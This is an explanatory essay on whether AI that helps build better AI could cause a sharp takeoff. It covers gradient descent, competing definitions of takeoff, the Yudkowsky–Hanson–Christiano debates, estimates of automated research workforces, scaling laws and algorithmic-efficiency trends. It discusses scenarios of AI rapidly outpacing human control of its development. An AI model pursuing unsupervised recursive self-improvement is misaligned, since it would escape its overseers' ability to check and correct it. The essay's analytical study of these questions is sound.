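# Would AI that trains better AI cause a sharp takeoff, and what would gradient-descent training have to change?

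## What are recursive self-improvement, takeoff and gradient descent?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which is then better at making the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when no machine could do any part of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so whether this process could cause a sharp takeoff has become a practical question. A sharp takeoff is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress, at the earlier pace, into months or less. Much of the doubt that this could happen comes from how current systems are made. Nearly all of them get their abilities from gradient descent, a simple rule for adjusting numbers, and they have improved in large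 part because companies trained them with more data and more computing power ("compute"). If data and compute explain most of the improvement, even a clever AI system has little left to discover.

The term recursive self-improvement has wider and narrower senses. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some AI companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to developing models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a wide sense that includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who used it in a stricter sense to mean an increase in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its skill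 at tasks.

Recursive self-improvement in the wide sense is already under way, so its existence alone is not evidence of a coming takeoff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that AI doing a growing share of research work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. The loop can run through people, AI agents, automatic tests and data centres, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. It does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

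### Gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as text or an image, and the weights determine the output. Training a network means searching for weights that give good outputs. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

One weight is enough to show how. Call it w, and let the error be (w − 3)². The error is zero when w is 3, but the rule does not start from that knowledge. It uses only the slope of the error at the present value of w, which here is 2(w − 3), and it computes

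new w = old w − step size × slope.

Gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The error is 9 and the slope is −6, so w moves to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the error falls to 5.76. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the second step takes w to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the steps shrink as w approaches it.

The rule changes only w, so the step size stayed at 0.1 throughout and the error function stayed the same. A step size of 0.5 would have brought w to 3 in a single step, and any step size above 1 would have moved it further from 3 each time, but the rule doesn't compare step sizes. If the error had been (w − 5)², the same rule would have moved w toward 5. Some common versions of gradient descent, such as Adam, adjust the step for each weight according to recent slopes, but they use a formula that researchers wrote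 and that training doesn't change.

*ReSI* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between self-improvement within a fixed algorithm and recursive self-improvement, in which each new version is better at optimizing the versions that follow. Gradient descent alone gives the first kind, because it applies the same update rule at every step.

### How a language model comes about

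A large language model has billions of weights or more, which are set in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 2.3 if that probability was one tenth and about 0.7 if it was one half. Gradient descent lowers the average error over the text, one batch at a time. The resulting model can continue almost any document and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and skill, but it has little tendency to be useful.

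In post-training, the next stage, companies usually train the model further on examples of good answers. This works like pre-training but uses far less text. They also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a score instead of a known next token. The model makes complete attempts at a task, and a program or another model grades them. Gradient descent then shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models learning from whether their own attempts succeed.

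So gradient descent sets the weights, in every one of these stages. Researchers set the rest:

- the architecture, which fixes the layout of the formula and the number of weights in it
- the data, and the mixture and order in which the model meets them
- the objective, that is, the error or the score
- the optimizer, the exact version of gradient descent
- the settings, such as the step size and the length of the run

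All this together is the training procedure. Programs as well as people can design parts of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that programs search for architectures and tune settings, and counts this among the weak improvement loops already running. Ord mentions work from 2016 in which AI found better optimization algorithms for training neural networks. Somebody had to set up each of these searches and give it its own objective. In an ordinary training run, gradient descent does not choose or revise the procedure that contains it.

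### Three routes by which AI could improve AI

Self-training means training a model on data, tasks or rewards that it or another model produced. In STaR, a simple example, the model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, gradient descent trains the model on those attempts, and the process repeats. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Each round changes the model's weights but usually leaves the training procedure the same.

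In automated AI research, AI systems work on the recipe for building a model. They propose a change to the architecture, the data or the optimizer, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. They can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory. Here too, a gain may not be recursive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that agents that make training cheaper improve the products of research without making the research process more efficient. The improvement is recursive only if those products then make the AI systems better at research.

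The remaining route is better chips. AI could design better chips for existing factories to make, or help develop new ways of manufacturing chips. Developers would then have more and faster chips to train and run better AI.

Ord calls the time it takes to go around such a loop once the generation time, and it differs greatly between the routes. Chan and colleagues argue that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. *From AGI to ASI* likewise argues that there is a limit to how much physical work can be sped up, which dampens the loop. Software also has delays. A new harness may be in use within the day, but a change to pre-training shows its full effect only after the next big training run, which can take three months or more, though that is still short compared with building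 a chip factory.

For this reason, the dispute about a sharp takeoff is mostly about self-training and automated AI research. Chan and colleagues call an acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion if better algorithms, data and code alone would cause it while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Faster chips could add to the acceleration later.

### What counts as a takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes "take off" as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Measuring how fast that happens requires choosing what to time, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen proposals.

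In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to an intellect vastly exceeding that of present humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But if AI passes people in some domains long before others, as another of the collected proposals assumes, there may be no particular date on which it became "roughly human-level", and so no clear point to measure from.

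Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs no such date. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year; otherwise it is fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval. Yudkowsky objected that the economy can lag far behind the technology. Self-driving cars may work for years before governments allow them on the road, and AI could become very powerful with little effect on output. Output might also never double within a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels this case "no takeoff", but Christiano's test does not single it out.

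Chan and colleagues define their criterion by the speed of AI progress itself: advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. At ten times the earlier pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. This is the most useful criterion for this question because the feedback loop acts on AI development first and on everything else later. Chan and colleagues allow that even AI that surpasses people generally might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation don't speed up too. However, the criterion needs a measure of AI progress that stays meaningful as the systems change, and they concede that a precise test for an intelligence explosion still has to be developed.

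These definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI went from human level to far beyond it in eight months, and that this would have taken ten years at the old pace. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale and an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but we couldn't classify it by Christiano's test until we saw how the economy changed.

A takeoff's speed is also different from its continuity. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls a takeoff continuous when AI roughly follows the path one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. A discontinuity is a jump well above that path, measured by how many years of earlier progress it equals. People often confuse "gradual" with "slow", but a continuous takeoff can be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.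 That essay discusses a forecast by the economic researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes, without a jump, from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on the measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of growth is the same.

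Evidence that AI progress is accelerating would not settle how capable AI could eventually become. As Ord stresses, growth that accelerates at first may turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve, with a plateau that could be near or many orders of magnitude away. Six months at ten times the old pace would bring five years of progress, which is a sharp takeoff by the "years into months" criterion even if progress then stops. Bostrom's definition does specify an end point, because it measures the time until superintelligence.

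### Insight, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

If the stock of chips stays roughly constant, progress has to come from using them better. An insight here means an idea that gives a better model from the same amount of compute. In the example with one weight, choosing a step size of 0.5 was a tiny insight because it replaced a long series of steps with one.

Algorithmic efficiency measures the combined effect of insights by how little compute is needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If a new procedure reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues draw on an estimate that software improvements alone double it about every 4.5 months, or increase it roughly sixfold in a year. They distinguish it from the efficiency of running a finished model. A company can use gains in running efficiency to run more copies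 of the same AI researcher, and gains in training efficiency to train a more capable one with the chips it has.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with three times the compute and a procedure twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's measured error falls as compute grows, make it possible to roughly convert a better procedure into an equivalent number of chips. But the two factors are not fully independent. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. Part of the gain from an algorithmic insight can therefore depend on having more chips, so past growth in algorithmic efficiency may overstate what research could achieve without them.

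Insights also vary in size, and how the large ones are distributed matters a good deal. Bostrom thought that AI could become very easy to improve further if one last key insight arrived when much else was ready. One participant in the reading group replied that this is conceivable but seems to happen rarely at a large scale, and that the same could be said of any project, with or without AI.

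## Why might AI that improves AI cause a sharp takeoff?

The argument for a sharp takeoff began with Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

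If people build a machine that designs AI better than they do, it should be able to design a better machine than they could, which means one better than itself. Its successor would be a better designer again, and the process could repeat. But repetition doesn't guarantee a sharp takeoff, because the gains could shrink at each step. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Each machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

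Good's conclusion therefore depends on how much each machine adds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) takes the missing premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the proportionality thesis. It says that raising a designer's intelligence by some amount raises the intelligence of what it can design by the same amount. If each machine is 10% better than its maker, ten rounds multiply ability by about 2.6 and fifty rounds by about 117. The time per round matters just as much, because fifty rounds would take 50 years at one a year but less than a year at one a week.

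Yudkowsky illustrates both conditions with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi ran his reactor at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the growth depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as a simple case to start from, not as evidence about AI. He asks whether AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gets back more than it puts in, and how quickly.

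### Changing the process that makes minds

Yudkowsky expects a high return because of how human intelligence developed. Evolution improved the brains of human ancestors through mutation, recombination and selection, and this process stayed essentially the same throughout the history of mammals. It did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. Human culture then added farming, science and computers, which made further discoveries easier, but nobody could use them to enlarge human brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. He infers that since progress was steady while the process of improvement stayed fixed, it should accelerate once the improved mind runs that process.

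This works only if the problem doesn't get harder faster than the minds working on it get better. Yudkowsky appeals to the fossil record to argue that it doesn't. If each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken something like ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, and it draws on a single lineage. He also thinks that selection pressures probably increased over the period, so the steps could have taken similar amounts of time even if the later one was harder. He argues that it would be an odd coincidence if engineers found that the difficulty rose sharply just after human level. That seems reasonable, but the fossil record doesn't show how hard it is to improve a transformer.

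Good also set the starting point higher than necessary. An AI could begin the process if it were very good at computer science, even if it were poor at charming people. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold is far above an improved genetic algorithm (a program that searches by imitating evolution) and significantly below the mathematician John von Neumann running at high speed in many parallel copies. He expects few cases in between a self-improving AI that runs out of improvements it can find unaided, because it is below the threshold, and one that grows rapidly because it is above it.

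Insight is a large part of why Yudkowsky expects the break to be sudden. MinibearRex (2012), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, summarises a 2008 post in which he names three ways the growth of intelligence can look discontinuous. In a cascade, one development makes others possible. In a cycle, a process feeds itself. An insight is an understanding that makes many other problems easier, and it can arrive in an afternoon, much faster than anyone can build a data centre. A project might make modest progress for years because its AI can't improve the most important parts of its design, and then find the idea that lets it. Yudkowsky's later paper lists such a breakthrough as one possible trigger. It also allows for a takeoff that starts in a mass of self-modifying programs, or after somebody spends an unprecedented amount on computing power for algorithms that still scale. So a sharp takeoff doesn't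 strictly need a great insight, though one would make it more abrupt.

Insights also keep the rounds of improvement short, because a project can apply them to chips it already has. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the proceeds are reinvested every hour. An AI would therefore have good reason to start by rewriting its software rather than wait for a chip factory.

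### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, which Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published as a book (MIRI, 2013). Hanson expected AI to develop much as the Industrial Revolution did. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Each invention gave other people something to build on, and industrialisation didn't happen at a single moment.

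Yudkowsky reconstructs the reasoning behind such a view and attributes it to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. Each contributor makes only a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, even when some contributors are AIs. An AI can do little for itself compared with what it can copy or buy from thousands of other firms and systems. A firm that finds an improvement may also earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it. The whole economy then speeds up together, and no project gets far ahead of the rest.

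Hanson has predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year, and a sharp takeoff could happen at that pace without any one project causing it. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about where the growth happens and how abruptly it begins.

Whether one project can pull ahead depends on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky points out that the richest country does not keep pulling away from the others, because knowledge crosses borders, whereas chimpanzees fell further behind human ancestors whose genes never reached them. He expected AI designs to differ too much for projects to trade improvements easily, but he conceded that sharing had sped up progress among open-source chess programs, and he moved somewhat toward Hanson's view. Chan and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a modest lead at the present pace.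 If the leader sped up tenfold and the delay stayed the same, the lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. The delay might shrink, though, since better AI would help the followers too.

### Weak research assistants come first

Paul Christiano shared Hanson's expectation of gradual change and applied it to AI research itself. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his central claim, that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. He expected AI to accelerate AI development slightly, then significantly, then radically. He thought this could still lead to runaway growth, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, but he saw no critical threshold at which the system's behaviour would suddenly change.

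Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops are not so smooth: a nuclear reactor with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001. He added that "before" might mean a month before, or an hour.

Simple arithmetic partly supports both arguments. Suppose human researchers supply one unit of improvement per round, and each unit leads AI to contribute k more in the next round. With k at 0.5, progress settles at 2 units a round. At 0.8 it settles at 5, at 0.9 at 10, and at 0.99 at 100. AI thus multiplies human progress well before it can sustain progress alone, as Christiano claims. Fermi's reactor behaved the same way. Each time he drew the control rod out a little, the neutron level rose and then levelled off at a higher value. But most of the increase comes as k gets close to 1. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 only doubles progress, while raising it from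 0.9 to 0.99 increases it tenfold. Growth just above the threshold is also slow. At 1.001, progress takes about 700 rounds to double. Neutrons go through that many rounds very quickly, but it would take a very long time with AI models that each take weeks or months to build. How abrupt the change looks depends on how fast k rises, which neither argument establishes.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mostly agrees with Christiano, because AI research mixes human and machine labour. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer human hours, and an AI that leaves people a thousandth of an hour of work is almost as good as one that leaves them none. A jump would require a stretch in which better AI brings no further benefit until it can suddenly do everything. Research laboratories suggest that partial ability is useful, since interns can do much of the work and leave the remaining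 problems to a brilliant professor.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a gap is human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in about seven million of the some 500 million years of animal evolution, a fraction equivalent to about one year of AI's history since 1955. Christiano answers that natural selection was not selecting for technology or science, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for a long time. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, and if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will probably have made it already. This argument weakens the analogy considerably, although it assumes that companies can recognise such a change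 in advance.

So far, events have fit Christiano's sequence better. Coding models were already helping some researchers when he and Yudkowsky argued, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. The stage in which AI is mediocre at improving AI has lasted years, rather than a month or an hour. We don't yet know whether much faster progress will follow. Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until the jump, so the two had trouble finding a prediction on which they differed.

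In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger respond to the broader criticism that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had spent too much time on recursive self-improvement. They reply that the main conclusion was that sufficiently smart AI would rapidly rise far above human ability, not that the first powerful AI would be a "seed AI", a small, clean program that understands and rewrites its own code. The argument was directed at people who thought that AI could not exceed humans by much, or that growth would carry on as before. Soares and Bensinger count AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, as a vindication because it passed human players without any recursive self-improvement.

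They also concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning would go, and that a large trained network may be too complicated for an AI to improve early on. AI might therefore do drastic things before it improves itself much. A commenter on the post disputed their history, because MIRI had planned to build a seed AI under its earlier name.

This defence better supports the claim that AI could become very capable than the claim that it could do so suddenly. AlphaZero shows that AI can exceed human skill in games with exact rules, but it learned under a training procedure that people had written, so it is little evidence about a loop that runs through AI research. Giving up the idea of a seed AI also matters less than it might seem. A seed AI would have had to understand its own workings, whereas a present-day AI system can change the training procedure and run gradient descent again,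 as human researchers do.

### A workforce of AI researchers

In the 2026 version of the argument, from Chan and colleagues, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Many ordinary improvements would be enough, without one decisive insight, provided that enough researchers were looking for them.

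To estimate how many there could be, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that amounts to a day's research. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, one human working day. This gives

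10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or 20 million. A day's research might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so they put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI with the ability of a human expert would need about as much computing power per token as present systems. If each token took 100 times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000 and the low end of the range to 20,000, still more than the number of researchers at any of these companies. At 10,000 times, the central figure would be 2,000 and the advantage would be gone. The estimate also assumes that all the computing power OpenAI has for running models would go to research, with none left for customers. A token count measures how much a model writes in eight hours, not whether it finishes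 the work an expert would finish in that time.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who doubts that an explosion will follow, estimated a workforce of similar size in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models. He took ChatGPT's reported 100 million users, guessed that each used it for a minute a day, doubled the computing power, and got about 140,000 AI researchers working at once. Because they would work around the clock, with better focus and communication than people, he thought they might match perhaps a million human researchers. That is half the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, which is close for estimates this rough. The disagreement is over what such a workforce could achieve.

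Adding millions of AI researchers once would give one large speed-up. For the acceleration to continue, the researchers would have to keep increasing their own number or ability. Chan and colleagues argue that even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, as much as the number of researchers in the United States grew in seven decades. They cite yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold in the price of running a model at a given level of ability. At those rates, a hundredfold expansion would take between eight months and a little over two years. Part of that fall in price comes from better hardware, so the expansion would take longer with software improvements alone.

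They also suggest that with a tenth of today's researchers, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but ten times as many researchers might not speed it up by as much. Companies have matched their hiring to the chips they own, and additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for computing power. Chan and colleagues list this as one of several frictions, along with improvements that get harder to find, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs. They judge that the loop could overcome these frictions, based on evidence they describe as preliminary and mixed.

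### Feedback loops that did not explode

Newman accepts that AI will help to improve AI but doubts that this is unusual. Teachers teach the next generation of teachers, yet education has not improved at a runaway pace. Engineers design chips with demanding software that runs better on better chips, yet chip progress has stayed under control. Evolution acts on mutation rates and mate choice, which in turn affect how species evolve.

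He uses an imaginary manufacturer to explain the lack of explosions. The firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than 16 years to recover its investment. The research helps pay for more research, but each round returns too little to fund a bigger one.

Teaching is the weakest of these comparisons. A pupil of a better teacher learns more but has the same kind of brain, and Newman names human intelligence as the limit on teaching ability. AI research would raise the equivalent limit. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between culture and a machine that can redesign itself. Evolution is harder to reconcile with his argument. He counts sexual reproduction as a fundamental innovation, and it changed the process that produces new organisms, but it did not lead to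 explosive progress within a few generations. Being able to change the process is evidently not enough for a sharp takeoff if the changes are rare and undirected.

Chip design resembles AI research more closely, but Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. A faster chip speeds up an engineer's tools but leaves the engineer with much of the job, while AI can replace people in a growing share of research tasks. By Newman's figures, if AI does half the tasks and people move to the other half, the effect is roughly that of doubling the staff. If AI does 90%, it is like having ten times as many people. By the same arithmetic, 99% would be like having a hundred times as many, and at 100% the size of the workforce would depend on the supply of chips instead of the number of people. Full automation differs from partial automation in degree, but most of the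 increase comes from automating the last few percent of tasks.

Even if progress no longer depends on human researchers, other limits remain. Newman expects the AI workforce to grow faster than the stock of chips, so that it would have more ideas than it could test. He also expects data written by humans to run short. And he expects each improvement to be harder than the last, as happened with chips. The research spending needed to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has risen drastically, and progress is slowing anyway. Once AI matches elite human researchers, he can imagine several years of progress at twice the usual pace, or no change in pace. He doesn't rule out rapid acceleration within months or years if AI researchers become much better than people. But if they still have to test their ideas on the same chips, twenty million of them would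 share the computing power that a few thousand people now use for experiments.

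## Is AI progress mostly scale, with little room for insight?

Twenty million AI researchers could speed up progress only if there were enough left for them to discover. Some doubt that there is, because people designed so little of a modern AI system. A seed AI would improve itself by rewriting its own code, but a language model's code is fairly short, and its ability lies in its weights. Nobody wrote the weights, and they aren't sorted into parts with separate jobs, as good software is. A model that inspected its own weights would struggle to find anything it could rewrite to make itself smarter.

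An AI could change the training procedure, but that costs far more than editing a program, because fully testing a change means training another model, and a large training run costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The more serious worry is that there may be little left to improve in the training procedure.

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, makes the historical case for this worry. Sutton observed that over seventy years, AI researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton concluded that general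 methods, above all search and learning, win in the long run because they keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

If Sutton is right, a brilliant machine's insights may contribute no more to AI progress than brilliant people's did. But he compared learning with hand-built knowledge and didn't ask how much better one learning method could be than another, which is what matters for AI systems that work on training procedures.

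### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. If the error falls as compute to the power −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. At that rate, halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million.

Scale therefore gives a reliable return that keeps getting more expensive. The same curve sets a high bar for insight, since an idea that halves the compute needed is worth only as much as twice the chips, in this case about 3% less error. (A small fall in error can still go with a large gain in what a model can do.)

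Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give their formula as

error = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a bigger model means less data.

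Kaplan and colleagues recommended the wrong balance between model size and training data. For every tenfold increase in compute, their recipe made the model about 5.4 times larger and the data only 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, each a little more than threefold. Later researchers traced the mistake to details such as the small size of the original models. The correction gave better models for the same compute, so it was an insight, although one about how to scale.

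### How fast efficiency has grown

Researchers estimate the contribution of insight by measuring algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. It found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, a 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, with 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7× a year. The original rate of Moore's law would have made chips 11 times better over the same period.

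Language models are harder to compare, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and estimated a gain of about 3× a year, or 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models could be compared even if nobody had run them on the same tests. Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports that the paper's main method gave 6× a year. Two alternative methods gave 10× and 20×.

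Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives much higher estimates. Scher found the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several scores on a broad index of ability, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights was nearly 60×. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2× to 30,000×.

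Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that the result was due to two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16× while the average fell to 44×. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that 3× a year was too low for what Scher was measuring.

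Scher measured how quickly developers can match a level of ability that somebody has already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example from Epoch AI's review, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The catch-up rate helps predict how fast smaller companies will follow the leaders, but it is a poor guide to how fast the leaders themselves could improve on a fixed set of chips, because distillation requires a more capable model that already exists.

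| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho's 2024 analysis | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Ho's own guess in Epoch AI's review | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

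The ranges of these estimates matter more than the central figures. Ho's 2024 analysis assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that companies with more compute may also have better algorithms, and that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Public data on post-training compute is also too limited to estimate a trend. Ho still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely because quite different methods support this, but he calls the evidence shoddy.

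### Dividing the credit

Training compute at the frontier has grown by four to five times a year. With growth of 5× in compute and 3× in efficiency, effective compute grows 15× a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 = 59%.

Compute accounts for 59% of the growth and efficiency for 41%. If efficiency grows 6× a year, compute's share falls to 47%, and at Ho's guess of 10×, it falls to 41%. These figures don't support the claim that progress is nearly all scale.

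A software-driven takeoff would require efficiency to improve much faster than it does now. If the stock of chips stopped growing and research continued as before, effective compute would grow 3× a year instead of 15×. Efficiency would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast to restore the old pace, and about 25 times as fast to reach ten times that pace. If efficiency now grows 6× a year rather than 3×, it would have to improve about 19 times as fast to reach ten times the old pace.

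It is also easy to count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how such a figure could be too high. Suppose a company uses 60% of the theoretical speed of its chips, buys many more, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get the figure back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times more efficient, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by also counting it as algorithmic progress. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and offers this as a guess about what Amodei meant.

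### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000× had come from. They trained small transformers on web text and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They tested:

- the activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer
- the way the model represents word order
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
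- the schedule for changing the step size during training
- the optimizer

For each change, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same error. No single change reduced the compute needed by as much as 2×, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. At this small scale, all the changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, reduced the compute needed by 7.9×. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, so the improvements overlap.

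Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so their estimates come from published work. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, may be worth 2×, better data 3×, and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) 1.6×. These bring the total to about 76×, which is still short of 22,000× by a factor of nearly 300.

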